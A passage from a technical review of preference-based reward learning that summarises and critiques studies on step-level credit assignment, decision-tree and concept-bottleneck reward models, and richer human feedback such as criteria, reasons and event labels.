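For text, researchers can model human attention more directly. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) uses predictions of how long people would spend reading each token to help a reward model judge responses. Accuracy was 69.23% when each reading time stayed with its own token, 70.18% when the method spread it evenly over nearby tokens, and 71.46% when it spread it along a fixed bell-shaped curve. Curves with learned shapes scored higher still. The first figure varied by almost five points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. All these versions used reading times, so the comparison does not show whether using them improves accuracy.

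### Searching an expert's demonstration

A demonstration provides information about the task itself. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give more weight to steps that resemble something an expert did. Their method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), takes each step of a labelled segment and searches the demonstrations for the most similar combination of state and action. The distance to that nearest match is $d_t$. A softmax turns the distances into weights, which then multiply the learned rewards:

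$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{H} e^{-d_k/\tau}}, \qquad S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

These weighted scores replace the plain returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Preference Transformer. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the closest matches. With $\tau = 1$ and distances of 1.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the weights are about 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same as in the earlier example. With step rewards of −1, 5 and 1, the segment's score is −0.1 + 3 + 0.3, or 3.2. SPW works with the negative reward because the weights only determine how much each step counts. If a person prefers this segment, training raises the middle reward six times as strongly as the first. Because the search fixes the weights in advance, the network can't offset a smaller reward with a larger weight, as Preference Transformer can.

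SPW is also an offline method, so it learns from fixed recordings. Taranovic and colleagues object that Verma and Metcalf's approach needs new interaction with the environment and much more data. Gao and colleagues used one demonstration and 100 or 200 preference labels for each of eight MetaWorld tasks. They avoided a popular collection of datasets that includes AntMaze and the locomotion tasks, because earlier work showed that policies can earn high returns there even with incorrect rewards.

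The table shows success rates averaged over the eight tasks. LiRE learns from rankings of several segments instead of from separate pairs. D-REX and SPW both use the demonstration, but D-REX uses it only to create extra comparisons in which the expert's behaviour is preferred.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
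| LiRE | 54% | 56% |
| D-REX | 47% | 45% |
| SPW | 62% | 69% |

SPW's largest gains were on a few tasks. With 100 labels, it succeeded 47% of the time at putting a lid on a box, compared with 2% for the independent-step model. On pulling a lever, both were already at 98%. LiRE did better than SPW at pulling a handle. Each result is an average of only five runs, which often differed by more than ten percentage points.

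Gao and colleagues also collected 200 labels from experienced human annotators on two tasks. SPW succeeded 56% of the time with the box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer. These results support using SPW with human labels, but the comparison had no independent-step model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Whether the demonstration puts credit in the right place

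Gao and colleagues compared learned step rewards with the true ones. On example segments from two tasks, SPW's rewards followed the true ones closely, while those of the independent-step model were almost flat. On another task, they used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the overall distributions of learned and true rewards, which was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the independent-step model. A model could match the distribution and still give high rewards to the wrong steps, so the example segments are more relevant evidence, but there are few of them.

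The paper attributes the flat rewards to the standard loss, which it says stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one is ahead. But the push only weakens, and at a lead of 1 it is still more than half as strong as when the segments are tied. A simpler explanation is that the standard loss pushes every step in a segment equally, so training on 100 labels does little to make the network learn differences between steps.

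When $\tau$ is infinite, SPW's weights are uniform and the method reduces to the independent-step model. Success was highest at $\tau = 0.7$ and clearly lower with uniform weights. As with Hindsight PRIOR, the comparison lacks a control with uneven but uninformative weights, such as the same distances assigned to the wrong steps. SPW also uses information from the demonstration that the independent-step model does not, so some improvement would be unsurprising.

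Gao and colleagues also tested the demonstration weights in the way Hindsight PRIOR uses its weights, to set targets in an added loss. On three tasks, this version averaged about 35% success with 100 labels, the same as the independent-step model. With 200 labels, it averaged 36%, compared with 32% for the independent-step model and 61% for SPW. They suggest that the added loss conflicts with the preference loss. The sign restriction may also contribute. In either case, weights that were useful in SPW helped little when used this way, so comparing final policies tests the weights and the training method together.

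### Good behaviour that the expert did not show

A demonstration usually shows only one way of doing a task. If the expert approaches a box from the left and a recorded robot approaches it just as well from the right, the robot's steps don't closely match any in the demonstration, so they get little weight. The reward model can still learn that these steps are good, because a low weight doesn't force a low reward, but it learns less about them from each label.

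The softmax weights don't show how far a segment as a whole is from the demonstration. Adding 10 to all three distances in the example leaves the weights at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A segment that looks nothing like the demonstration can therefore get weights just as uneven as one that follows it closely, and the differences between those weights may come from irrelevant details of the robot's position.

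Weighting steps by their similarity to a demonstration also makes mistakes harder to learn from. Suppose a robot follows the expert's path, drops the lid at the last moment and loses the comparison. The drop is unlike anything in the demonstration, so it gets a low weight, and the label mostly lowers the rewards of the good steps before it. Other comparisons in which similar steps win can correct this, but the model will be slow to learn that dropping the lid lost the comparison.

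The MetaWorld results provide little evidence on how serious these problems are. The demonstrations came from policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the recorded segments came from the training of similar algorithms, so good behaviour in the recordings probably resembled the demonstration. Gao and colleagues show that similarity to the expert is a poor reward by itself. A method that rewarded closeness to the demonstration, without any preferences, succeeded less than 2% of the time at opening a drawer and never at pulling a lever. More varied demonstrations would give the search better matches, but they are expensive to collect, which is why Gao and colleagues used preferences.

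## Reward functions written as decision trees

Hindsight PRIOR and SPW change how much credit each step gets, but a neural network still computes the reward, so it is hard to see which feature of a step earned it. A decision tree shows this by sorting steps into groups with a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether a robot has reached its goal, and giving every step in a group the same reward.

### Counting visits to each leaf

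Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn these trees from comparisons of behaviour. Each test checks whether one number in the state or action, such as height or speed, reaches a threshold. The answer determines which test comes next, until the step arrives at a leaf, an end point of the tree with a fixed reward. If a trajectory spends $n_l$ steps in leaf $l$, and that leaf's reward is $r_l$, its predicted return is

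$$\hat R = \sum_l n_l\, r_l$$

Suppose a tree for a wheeled robot gives a reward of 3 for each step at the goal. Everywhere else, a second test gives −1 if the robot is touching an obstacle and 0.1 if it isn't. A robot that spends 10 steps on open floor, 5 against an obstacle and 2 at the goal has a return of 1 − 5 + 6 = 2. The breakdown shows that the collision cancelled most of the 6 earned at the goal. If the robot had spent those 5 steps on open floor instead, its return would have been 7.5.

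A tree assigns the same reward to every step in a leaf, even if the robot never repeats a step exactly, so the labels have to determine only a few rewards and the boundaries between leaves.

The breakdown accounts exactly for the model's prediction, so it is faithful to the model. Whether a leaf's reward is justified depends on how the algorithm builds the tree.

### Four stages of building a tree

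Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, doesn't work on yes-or-no tests, because a small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the result. Bewley and Lecue therefore split the problem into four stages.

The first stage treats each trajectory as a single item and estimates its return from the comparisons. It uses Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but assumes that errors of judgement are normally distributed.

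The second stage turns these estimates into leaf rewards. It divides each trajectory's estimated return equally among its steps, then gives each leaf the average share of the steps in it. If trajectory $i$ has an estimated return $g_i$, lasts $T_i$ steps and spends $n_{il}$ of them in leaf $l$, the reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

The equal division credits steps that contributed nothing to the return. Suppose one 10-step trajectory spends 8 steps in a corridor and 2 at the goal, and has an estimated return of 10. Another spends all 10 steps in the corridor and has an estimated return of 0. Rewards of 5 at the goal and 0 in the corridor would reproduce both returns exactly. The formula instead gives 1 at the goal and 8/18, or about 0.44, in the corridor. The predicted returns are about 5.6 and 4.4, which puts the trajectories in the right order but rewards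 the robot for staying in the corridor.

Bewley and Lecue first tried least-squares regression, which would find the exact answer here. On real data, it gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step. They chose the equal division because it was more robust. Equal division also lets the algorithm calculate each leaf's reward separately, which makes the next stage fast.

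In the third stage, the algorithm grows the tree one test at a time, up to 100 leaves. It tries every available feature and threshold, and adds the test that most reduces the variation in step shares within the leaves. In the fourth stage, it removes tests one by one until one leaf is left. It then picks the version with the lowest loss on the preference labels plus a small penalty for each leaf, because larger trees take longer to read.

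*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) changed the third stage. The new version adds the test that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, because reducing the variation within leaves is only loosely related to predicting preferences. It also regrows the whole tree whenever new labels arrive, because growing it from its current state had kept poor early tests in place. The first stage now uses Bradley-Terry, which made little difference, and the method still divides credit equally.

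### Labels from programs and from people

Bewley and Lecue tested the original algorithm on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a small maze to reach food, and driving a car around obstacles to a goal. They recorded trajectories from an agent as it trained on the true reward. A program then made 600 comparisons between trajectories, which would take a person about an hour. New agents trained on the resulting trees matched the original agent on the pendulum and the car, and did slightly worse on the other two tasks.

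The maze tree had nine leaves, and plotting them on the maze revealed a small mistake. The highest-reward leaf extended below the food, and some agents stopped there. In another run, the program labelled new behaviour during training, and the highest-reward leaf began at 7.95 across and 8.06 up, almost exactly where the food began, at 8 in both directions.

The researchers then showed the same recordings to 62 people, who rated ten pairs for each task. The trees built from their ratings worked nearly as well as the program's on the spacecraft and the pendulum, but failed on the maze and the car. In the maze, one large positive leaf covered the whole upper third, so agents reached it and had no reason to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, and the equal division had credited both parts of the route.

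In another experiment, one of the two researchers labelled behaviour while the agent trained. With the spacecraft, the first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. Spreading the same number of labels over 190 training episodes instead of 100 gave a tree that penalised descending too fast, and the agent landed softly. The cause of the crash was visible in the first tree, although this was only one run with one expert judge.

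### A car rewarded for facing away from its goal

With the survey labels, the car sometimes reached its goal and sometimes made no attempt to. The first two tests in its tree sensibly gave a large reward for being very close to the goal and a smaller one for being fairly close. Further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor around its starting position. Inside the corridor, it rewarded the car for facing more than about 125 degrees away from the goal.

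Bewley and Lecue trace both faults to the recordings. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, usually by driving straight along the corridor. When obstacles stood in the way, successful cars often turned away from the goal to get round them, while many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many steps. Facing away was therefore more common in good trajectories, so under the equal division it counted as a cause of success.

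Counting leaf visits also showed how the faulty reward affected training. Within 50 episodes, the agent learned to avoid the penalty for leaving the corridor, then explored little else. In one late episode, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it and still scored in the top tenth of episodes on the learned reward.

The program's labels for the same recordings produced a good tree, so the recordings can't be the whole explanation. Human judgements were less consistent, and Bewley and Lecue suspect that people didn't penalise collisions reliably enough for the algorithm to add a test for them. The survey also chose pairs at random, whereas the program mostly compared trajectories that looked promising or uncertain under the current tree.

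### Trees against neural networks in the air

The most thorough comparison of decision trees with neural networks is in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023). A simulated fast jet had to follow another aircraft on a straight path, chase one that turned at random, or approach a runway. Engineers helped define 30 features for all three tasks, including distance, altitude, roll angle and whether the other aircraft was in the line of sight. A program used a hand-written reward to make 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories.

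The table shows how much true return agents lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one. A loss of 0 means no difference, 1 means the agent did as badly as random flying, and a negative number means it did better than with the true reward. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new growth rule | Tree, original growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
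| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The network did best on every task, but the new growth rule more than halved the loss on two of them. The trees had about 20 leaves. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees come closer to the network's performance when the true reward has more thresholds and sudden jumps. The true reward for Follow changes smoothly with distance and angle, and a tree can only approximate a smooth change with a series of constant steps. As the researchers acknowledge, three tasks that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm this.

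On Follow and Land, the new trees predicted the preference labels more accurately than the networks, but agents trained with the trees did worse. This accuracy is on the same comparisons used to build the trees, and the growth rule directly minimises errors on them. On separate trajectories, the networks ranked returns better than the trees on some tasks and about equally well on others.

The trees needed no more labels than the networks. Cutting the comparisons to a quarter caused no major drop in performance for either, and both tolerated about 20% incorrect labels. The networks performed better in most of these tests, though the gap tended to narrow as the data got worse.

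The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It gave a low reward below an altitude of 50, exactly where the true reward has a large penalty, and agents went below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. But the true reward also favours a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3. The tree also tested features that the true reward doesn't use. One leaf contained a single step, far from the other aircraft, that had received a high reward only because the rest of its trajectory was good.

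Because each leaf reward is an average, readers can trace it back to the labels more directly than they could trace a neural network's reward. In a smaller version of the Chase tree that tested only distance and altitude, the low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one of these four was paired with a trajectory that had visited the neighbouring leaf and stayed above the altitude threshold. The program preferred the higher-flying aircraft every time.

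These experiments don't show that trees can capture a pilot's judgement. The hand-written rewards used only features from the list of 30, so a good tree was possible in principle, but a real pilot may care about something that isn't on the list. Bewley and colleagues planned to work with real experts and suggested learning a separate tree for each expert to compare their priorities.

### Trees that learn from images

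A threshold on one number works for altitude but not for an image, where a single pixel means almost nothing. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each yes-or-no test with a small trainable function of the whole input. For an input $x$, the probability of going left is

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w + b)\big)$$

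where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $w$ holds one weight for each input number, $b$ shifts the boundary, and $\beta$ controls how sharp it is. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the reward is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by these probabilities. Small changes in the weights now cause small changes in the reward, so gradient descent can train the whole tree on preference labels at once.

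After training, the tree can keep this soft average or use only the most probable leaf. If one test sends a step left with probability 0.6, and the left and right leaves have rewards of 1 and 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the single-leaf reward is 1. People can follow the path to a single leaf. The soft average mixes every path, but it also gives the agent a signal when it is getting closer to a boundary.

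Kalra and Brown compared both versions with neural networks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. In the digit grids, each square shows a handwritten digit whose value is the reward. Results for the grids are percentages of the best possible return, while the CartPole and Atari figures are averages over the middle half of the results. For Atari, the researchers also trained trees with a penalty for tests that send inputs one way more often than the other, because some leaves were unreachable without it.

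| Task | Neural network | Tree, soft average | Tree, single leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (maximum 200) | 179.5 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Digits 0–3 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Digits 0–9 | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Breakout | 48.9 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Breakout, with penalty | 48.9 | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Beam Rider | 254.9 | 94.9 | 64.1 |
| Beam Rider, with penalty | 254.9 | 30.2 | 7.6 |

The trees matched the networks on the simple tasks but did much worse on the Atari games. The best Breakout tree had a higher average score than the network, 83.5 against 58.3, but its scores varied enormously between runs. The digit results are for leaves that can take any reward within a set range. Leaves limited to a fixed list of rewards reached only 72% and 80% of the best return.

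Using a single leaf also made preference predictions less accurate. On held-out comparisons of digits 0–9, accuracy was 92.4% for the network, 90.8% for the soft tree and 81.8% for the single-leaf version. Training fits only the soft tree to the preference labels, so the single-leaf version that people can read is an approximation of the trained model.

### Faults in rewards that seemed to work

In CartPole, the program ranked trajectories higher when the pole stayed upright and the cart stayed on a marked stretch of track. The trajectories came from random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart left the track. Maps of the tree's three tests showed that they depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. Agents trained on this reward earned perfect scores from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the track, their scores fell to about 8, compared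 with 185 for agents trained on the true reward. The neural network's reward failed in the same way, with a score of about 9.

Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because the agent performs well until conditions change. The problem was visible in the tree before any agent had trained on it. But the fault was a missing test, which a reader would notice only if they already knew that the cart's position mattered. The car's reward for facing backwards is easier to catch because it looks wrong to anyone who knows the task.

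For the Atari games, the researchers sorted game screens by their probability of going left at each test in the tree and looked at the two extremes. In Breakout, the tree appeared to reward screens with many missing bricks instead of the moment when the ball hits a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and a low one when the ship exploded, probably because the screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on either this reward or the neural network's moved to one side and stayed alive without firing, so the tree made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it.

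Two screens can differ in many ways, so the reader has to guess which difference the test responds to. It is plausibly the yellow flash, but Kalra and Brown did not edit the flash out of the image to see whether the reward changed.

### The price of a readable reward

Kalra and Brown object that the earlier trees need hand-made features and a complicated procedure that can't handle images. Bewley and colleagues had already considered training trees by gradient descent but rejected the idea because tests that combine many features are much harder to read. The aircraft tree had 17 leaves, and its rules could be written out in words, such as "altitude below 50". The tree for ten digits had at most 16 leaves, yet Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits. Readability therefore depends at least as much on the tests as on the size of the tree. Hand-made features limit the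 earlier method, but they also make its rules intelligible.

Features also determine how much of the past a tree can take into account. Both kinds of tree add up independent step rewards, so unlike the recurrent networks, they can't track whether an agent has picked up a key. Designers can supply some history, but they have to know in advance what to include. The aircraft features include changes since the previous step, and the Atari trees receive four frames at a time. Bewley and Lecue accept that adding up step rewards may seriously misrepresent human judgement, and say they do it for mathematical convenience. They showed clips side by side on a loop so that people could review every part, which they hoped would reduce the influence of striking moments and endings.

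Bewley and colleagues argue that some users will accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a reward they can check, and they expect better ways of growing trees to reduce that loss. Their argument seems reasonable for the aircraft tasks, where the loss was 4% to 12% of the gap between the true reward and random flying. It is harder to defend for Atari, where Kalra and Brown call their results mixed. They suspect that single-leaf rewards change too rarely to guide learning, which would make the most readable version of a reward the hardest to learn from.

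They also suggest training a tree to imitate an existing neural reward model, so that the agent could keep using the network's reward while people inspect the tree. The tree would then approximate the agent's reward, and its breakdown of that reward would be only as accurate as the approximation. In all the examples so far, the people reading the trees were the researchers, who already knew the true reward.

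## Asking people to give reasons or name the criteria

Bewley and Lecue asked people only which clip of a simulated car they preferred, and the resulting tree rewarded the car for facing away from its goal. The raters could probably have explained that they rejected a clip because the car hit an obstacle. Preference Transformer must also infer which moments mattered from people's choices alone. Another approach is to ask evaluators for their reasons.

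### Marking the errors in an answer

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark errors in paragraph-long answers that a language model had written from source passages. The workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted whether the answer left out important information.

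Pairs of workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error or a clause was irrelevant. The team therefore trained one reward model to score the relevance of each clause, one to score the factual accuracy of each sentence, and one to score the completeness of the whole answer. The relevance and factuality models give a segment +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. The policy's reward is a sum of the three models' scores, weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

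Suppose an answer has two single-clause sentences, both relevant, but the second is false. If the answer's completeness score is 0.2, it earns 0.6 for relevance, 0.5 − 0.5 for facts and 0.06 for completeness, a total of 0.66. If the second sentence were true and the other scores stayed the same, the total would be 1.66, so the breakdown shows that the error lowered the reward by 1.

The same workers also compared whole answers, and the team trained a standard reward model on those preferences. It predicted 57.2% of held-out preferences, while the completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. This suggests that people judge completeness more consistently than overall quality. It doesn't show that the separate rewards predict overall preferences better, because the two models predicted different judgments.

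Policies trained on the separate rewards made fewer errors of each kind than policies trained on overall preferences. When workers judged overall quality on 200 questions, they favoured the separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the standard reward in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap of 61 wins to 49 could easily be due to chance.

### Letting annotators choose the criteria

Wu and colleagues fixed the types of error in advance, whereas Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name their own criteria. For example, a robot arm might use a spatula to move toast to a plate but drop it, and in another attempt pick the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. An annotator would find it hard to say which attempt is better overall but could easily say which is more hygienic.

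In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), annotators watch videos of two complete attempts side by side. They type in the criteria they care about, then choose the better attempt on each criterion or call the two equal. On some tasks, the researchers supplied the criteria instead.

A single reward model learns all the criteria. It starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. Given the name of a criterion $k$ and the camera images up to the current step, $o_{1:t}$, it outputs a score for that step. The score for attempt $A$ on that criterion is the sum over its steps:

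$$\hat R(A \mid k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(o_{1:t}, k)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula applies to each criterion separately, and training minimises the usual loss over every criterion that has a label. Because the criteria are text, the model can use what it has already learned about language to treat "speed" and "fast" as similar.

The policy learns by imitating all the recorded attempts, good and bad. Its instructions include each attempt's total score on a chosen set of criteria, such as "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1", where 0 is the dataset average, so it learns how behaviour differs between high and low scores. After training, a user can request high scores on every criterion or a different combination of scores without retraining the policy.

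The researchers tested FPL on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The table shows success rates. In the first row, the robot imitates demonstrations and its own successful attempts. The methods in the next two rows use one overall preference per pair and train the policy the same way FPL does.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
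|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preferences, extra pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

FPL gets several labels from each pair, so it might have done better only because it had more labels. The row with extra pairs tests this by using as many overall preferences as FPL had labels, except on the shorts, where collecting that many would have cost too much. The extra preferences made little difference on average.

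The cube task favours FPL by design. The robot must put a cube in whichever of three bowls the user requests, and an overall preference can't represent that request, so the other methods could hardly do better than chance. Excluding this task, FPL averages 73%, compared with 40% for imitation and 39% for overall preferences with extra pairs. The lead is still large, though each result is quite uncertain because there were 20 attempts per task.

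In one simulated task, separate criteria helped a policy combine two qualities that the recordings never showed together. The recordings included fast and slow placements of a nut on a left peg, but only slow placements on a right peg. When the researchers requested speed and the right peg together, the FPL policy took about 253 steps, compared with 392 to 396 for policies trained on overall preferences. In another simulated task, which involved moving two objects in the right order, FPL succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a policy trained on overall preferences with extra labels. That difference was smaller than the standard error of FPL's result.

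### Rewards while setting a table

Torne and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards during one attempt at setting a table. The reward trained on overall preferences spiked near the end, although the robot had not completed any major part of the task at that point. The rewards for individual criteria rose around the relevant events, such as when the robot placed the large plate, small plate, cup or cutlery.

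Labels for a single criterion narrow down where the credit belongs. An overall preference between two table settings could depend on any item, but a label for the cup should depend only on the cup. Across many pairs, a well-placed plate appears about as often in attempts that win on the cup as in attempts that lose, so the plate's placement doesn't help predict the label. However, as with the recurrent networks, a model that sees the history could give the reward for a well-placed cup only at the last step and still fit every label.

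The plot suggests that this model did not wait, but it covers one attempt and only some of the criteria. The researchers had also chosen the criteria for this task in advance, including the placement of each item. The annotators never marked when each placement happened, but the criteria specified which parts of the task the model had to detect.

The timing of the rewards can't explain the robot's success either, because FPL trains its policy on the total score for each attempt. Moving a reward from the middle of an attempt to the end wouldn't change that total. As with PAWS, which trains on segment totals, good policies show that the totals are useful but don't show that the step rewards are right.

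### Ticking reasons from a list

Annotators can also explain an overall preference. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared clips of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles to a goal. They chose a clip and ticked one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The dataset had 350 comparisons, but the paper doesn't say how many people made them.

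The model is a small neural network that takes measurements at each step, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. One output gives the step's reward. Another uses the average of the network's internal features over the clip to predict which reasons the person ticked. Training minimises three losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, and $L_{\text{reason}}$ is a cross-entropy loss for each possible reason. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a regularisation term that penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

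The predicted reasons don't enter the reward calculation. They affect it only through the internal features that both outputs share. The model can therefore correctly predict that someone will tick "safe clearance" while its reward depends on something else. Averaging over the clip also removes any information about when the robot passed the obstacle safely.

The paper plots preference accuracy on held-out comparisons but gives no numbers, and claims only that learning was stable in every version. With 35 comparisons held out, one answer changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points, so only a large effect would be noticeable.

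Nayak and colleagues then trained policies on the task's own reward plus the learned human reward. Three annotators compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy had produced it. Each cell of the table gives two results, the first with a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward and the second with a weight of 0.2.

| Training losses | Success rate | Chosen by annotators |
|---|---|---|
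| Preferences only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Preferences and regularisation | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Adding reasons to a model trained only on preferences helped considerably, especially in the annotators' judgement, but regularisation helped at least as much and needed no extra labels. With regularisation already in place, adding reasons raised success by about three points at one weight and lowered it by about eight at the other, and annotators liked the behaviour no better. The clearest remaining sign that reasons helped is that robots kept slightly further from obstacles when trained with all three losses than with only preferences and regularisation. Much of the benefit of reasons may therefore have come from smoothing the reward in general, which was also a concern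 with Hindsight PRIOR.

### Marking where progress was lost

Another way to get information about individual steps is to ask what happened instead of which attempt was better. In *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the reward model estimates how much of a task a robot has completed, from 0 to 1. The robot trains on a reward for success plus the change in this estimate, and adding that change is a form of potential-based shaping.

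Researchers often train progress estimates on the time elapsed in successful demonstrations, so that halfway through counts as 0.5. A model trained this way may keep raising its estimate even when something goes wrong. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while a cup falls out of the gripper, the robot earns a reward of about 0.1 for dropping the cup. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but such errors can make learning that policy much slower.

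Nie and colleagues correct this by having annotators mark four kinds of event and a reference point for each:

- In a stall, progress stays about the same as at the reference point.
- In a regression with recovery, progress is lower during the loss than before it or after the recovery.
- When there is no further progress, the estimate should not exceed its reference value before the recording ends.
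- In an unrecovered regression, progress falls below the reference value and does not return to it.

Nobody has to judge how complete the task is after the cup falls, only that it is less complete than before. If $p_a$ is the estimate before an unrecovered loss and $p_t$ is the estimate at a later moment, the loss is

$$\ell = \big[\max(0,\; p_t - p_a + 0.1)\big]^2$$

If the estimate was 0.6 before the cup fell and 0.65 afterwards, the loss is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. The loss is zero if the later estimate is 0.5 or below. Successful demonstrations without such events still use elapsed time, which sets the overall scale.

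The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the recordings independently. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 88% of the time, and another reviewer examined the disagreements.

To test whether these event labels help more than preferences, the researchers trained several versions from the same starting model. One version learned to choose successful attempts over failed ones and chose correctly in 95.0% of held-out pairs, but policies trained with its reward succeeded only 19.4% of the time, averaged over training on four simulated tasks. Policies averaged 19.6% with the version trained on neither preferences nor event labels, and 36.7% with the version trained on event labels. A control trained on the same mixture of recordings without using the event labels averaged 19.1%, so the mixture doesn't explain the gain.

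The comparison doesn't show that a standard reward model would do as badly. In a standard model, the same step rewards produce both the preference and the training signal. Here, the robot's reward came from the progress estimate, while the preferences trained a separate output and could affect that estimate only through the network's shared layers. The preferences also came from whether each attempt succeeded, not from human judgement. Each version used only one trained reward model, although the researchers repeated the policy training five times.

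Event labels don't work well alone. The model trained without elapsed-time labels satisfied the most relations on held-out recordings, but its estimates stayed between about 0.001 and 0.005, too small a range to guide the robot. The model trained with both kinds of labels had a useful range, but after an unrecovered loss of progress, its estimate was below the reference value in only 54% of held-out comparisons, up from 42% without event labels. The policies improved substantially even though the reward model's estimates often didn't reflect lost progress.

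Nie and colleagues also tested the full system on real robots, training each policy for 30 minutes. On three insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, average success was 60.0%. The average was 37.8% with Robometer, an existing reward model trained partly on preferences between attempts, and about 23% with a reward only for success.

### Building the reward from named concepts

FPL and event labels give the reward model more information, but a large neural network still computes each score. A concept-bottleneck model instead predicts a set of named concepts and calculates its answer from those alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten concepts to score language-model responses, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

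$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is the response's score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is the importance of that concept for the prompt. Correctness might have a large weight for a factual question and a small one for a poem.

Labelling ten concepts for every pair of responses would be expensive, so the method chooses which labels to request. The best strategy requested the labels that should most reduce the model's uncertainty. Accuracy on the concepts rose faster with this strategy than with random requests, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. The paper reports 320 acquired samples and a training buffer capacity of 32,000, but not how many labels the model needs to reach a given accuracy.

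More accurate concept scores may not improve preference predictions, because errors in different concepts can cancel in the sum, just as errors in step rewards can. The experiment also didn't include a reward model without concepts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether naming concepts reduces accuracy. GPT-4o, rather than a person, compared the responses on each concept, and the researchers calculated the preferences as a weighted sum of its answers. Those preferences therefore depended only on the ten concepts, which may not be true of a human evaluator's preferences.

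Even the concept scores may not mean what their names suggest. Laguna and colleagues warn that models of this kind can leak information, so a score labelled "helpfulness" might also reflect length. The weighted sum would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand what earned the reward.

### Time, hindsight and missing criteria

Asking for more detail does not always take more time. Wu and colleagues' workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, the same as to compare four answers to one question. FPL's annotators took about 1.85 times as long per label when they gave only an overall preference, because they had to watch two videos for each label. At that rate, though, labelling a pair on five criteria takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. In Nie and colleagues' work, marking the events in five flawed attempts took about one minute per real-robot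 task, but their model had already trained on tens of thousands of labelled recordings.

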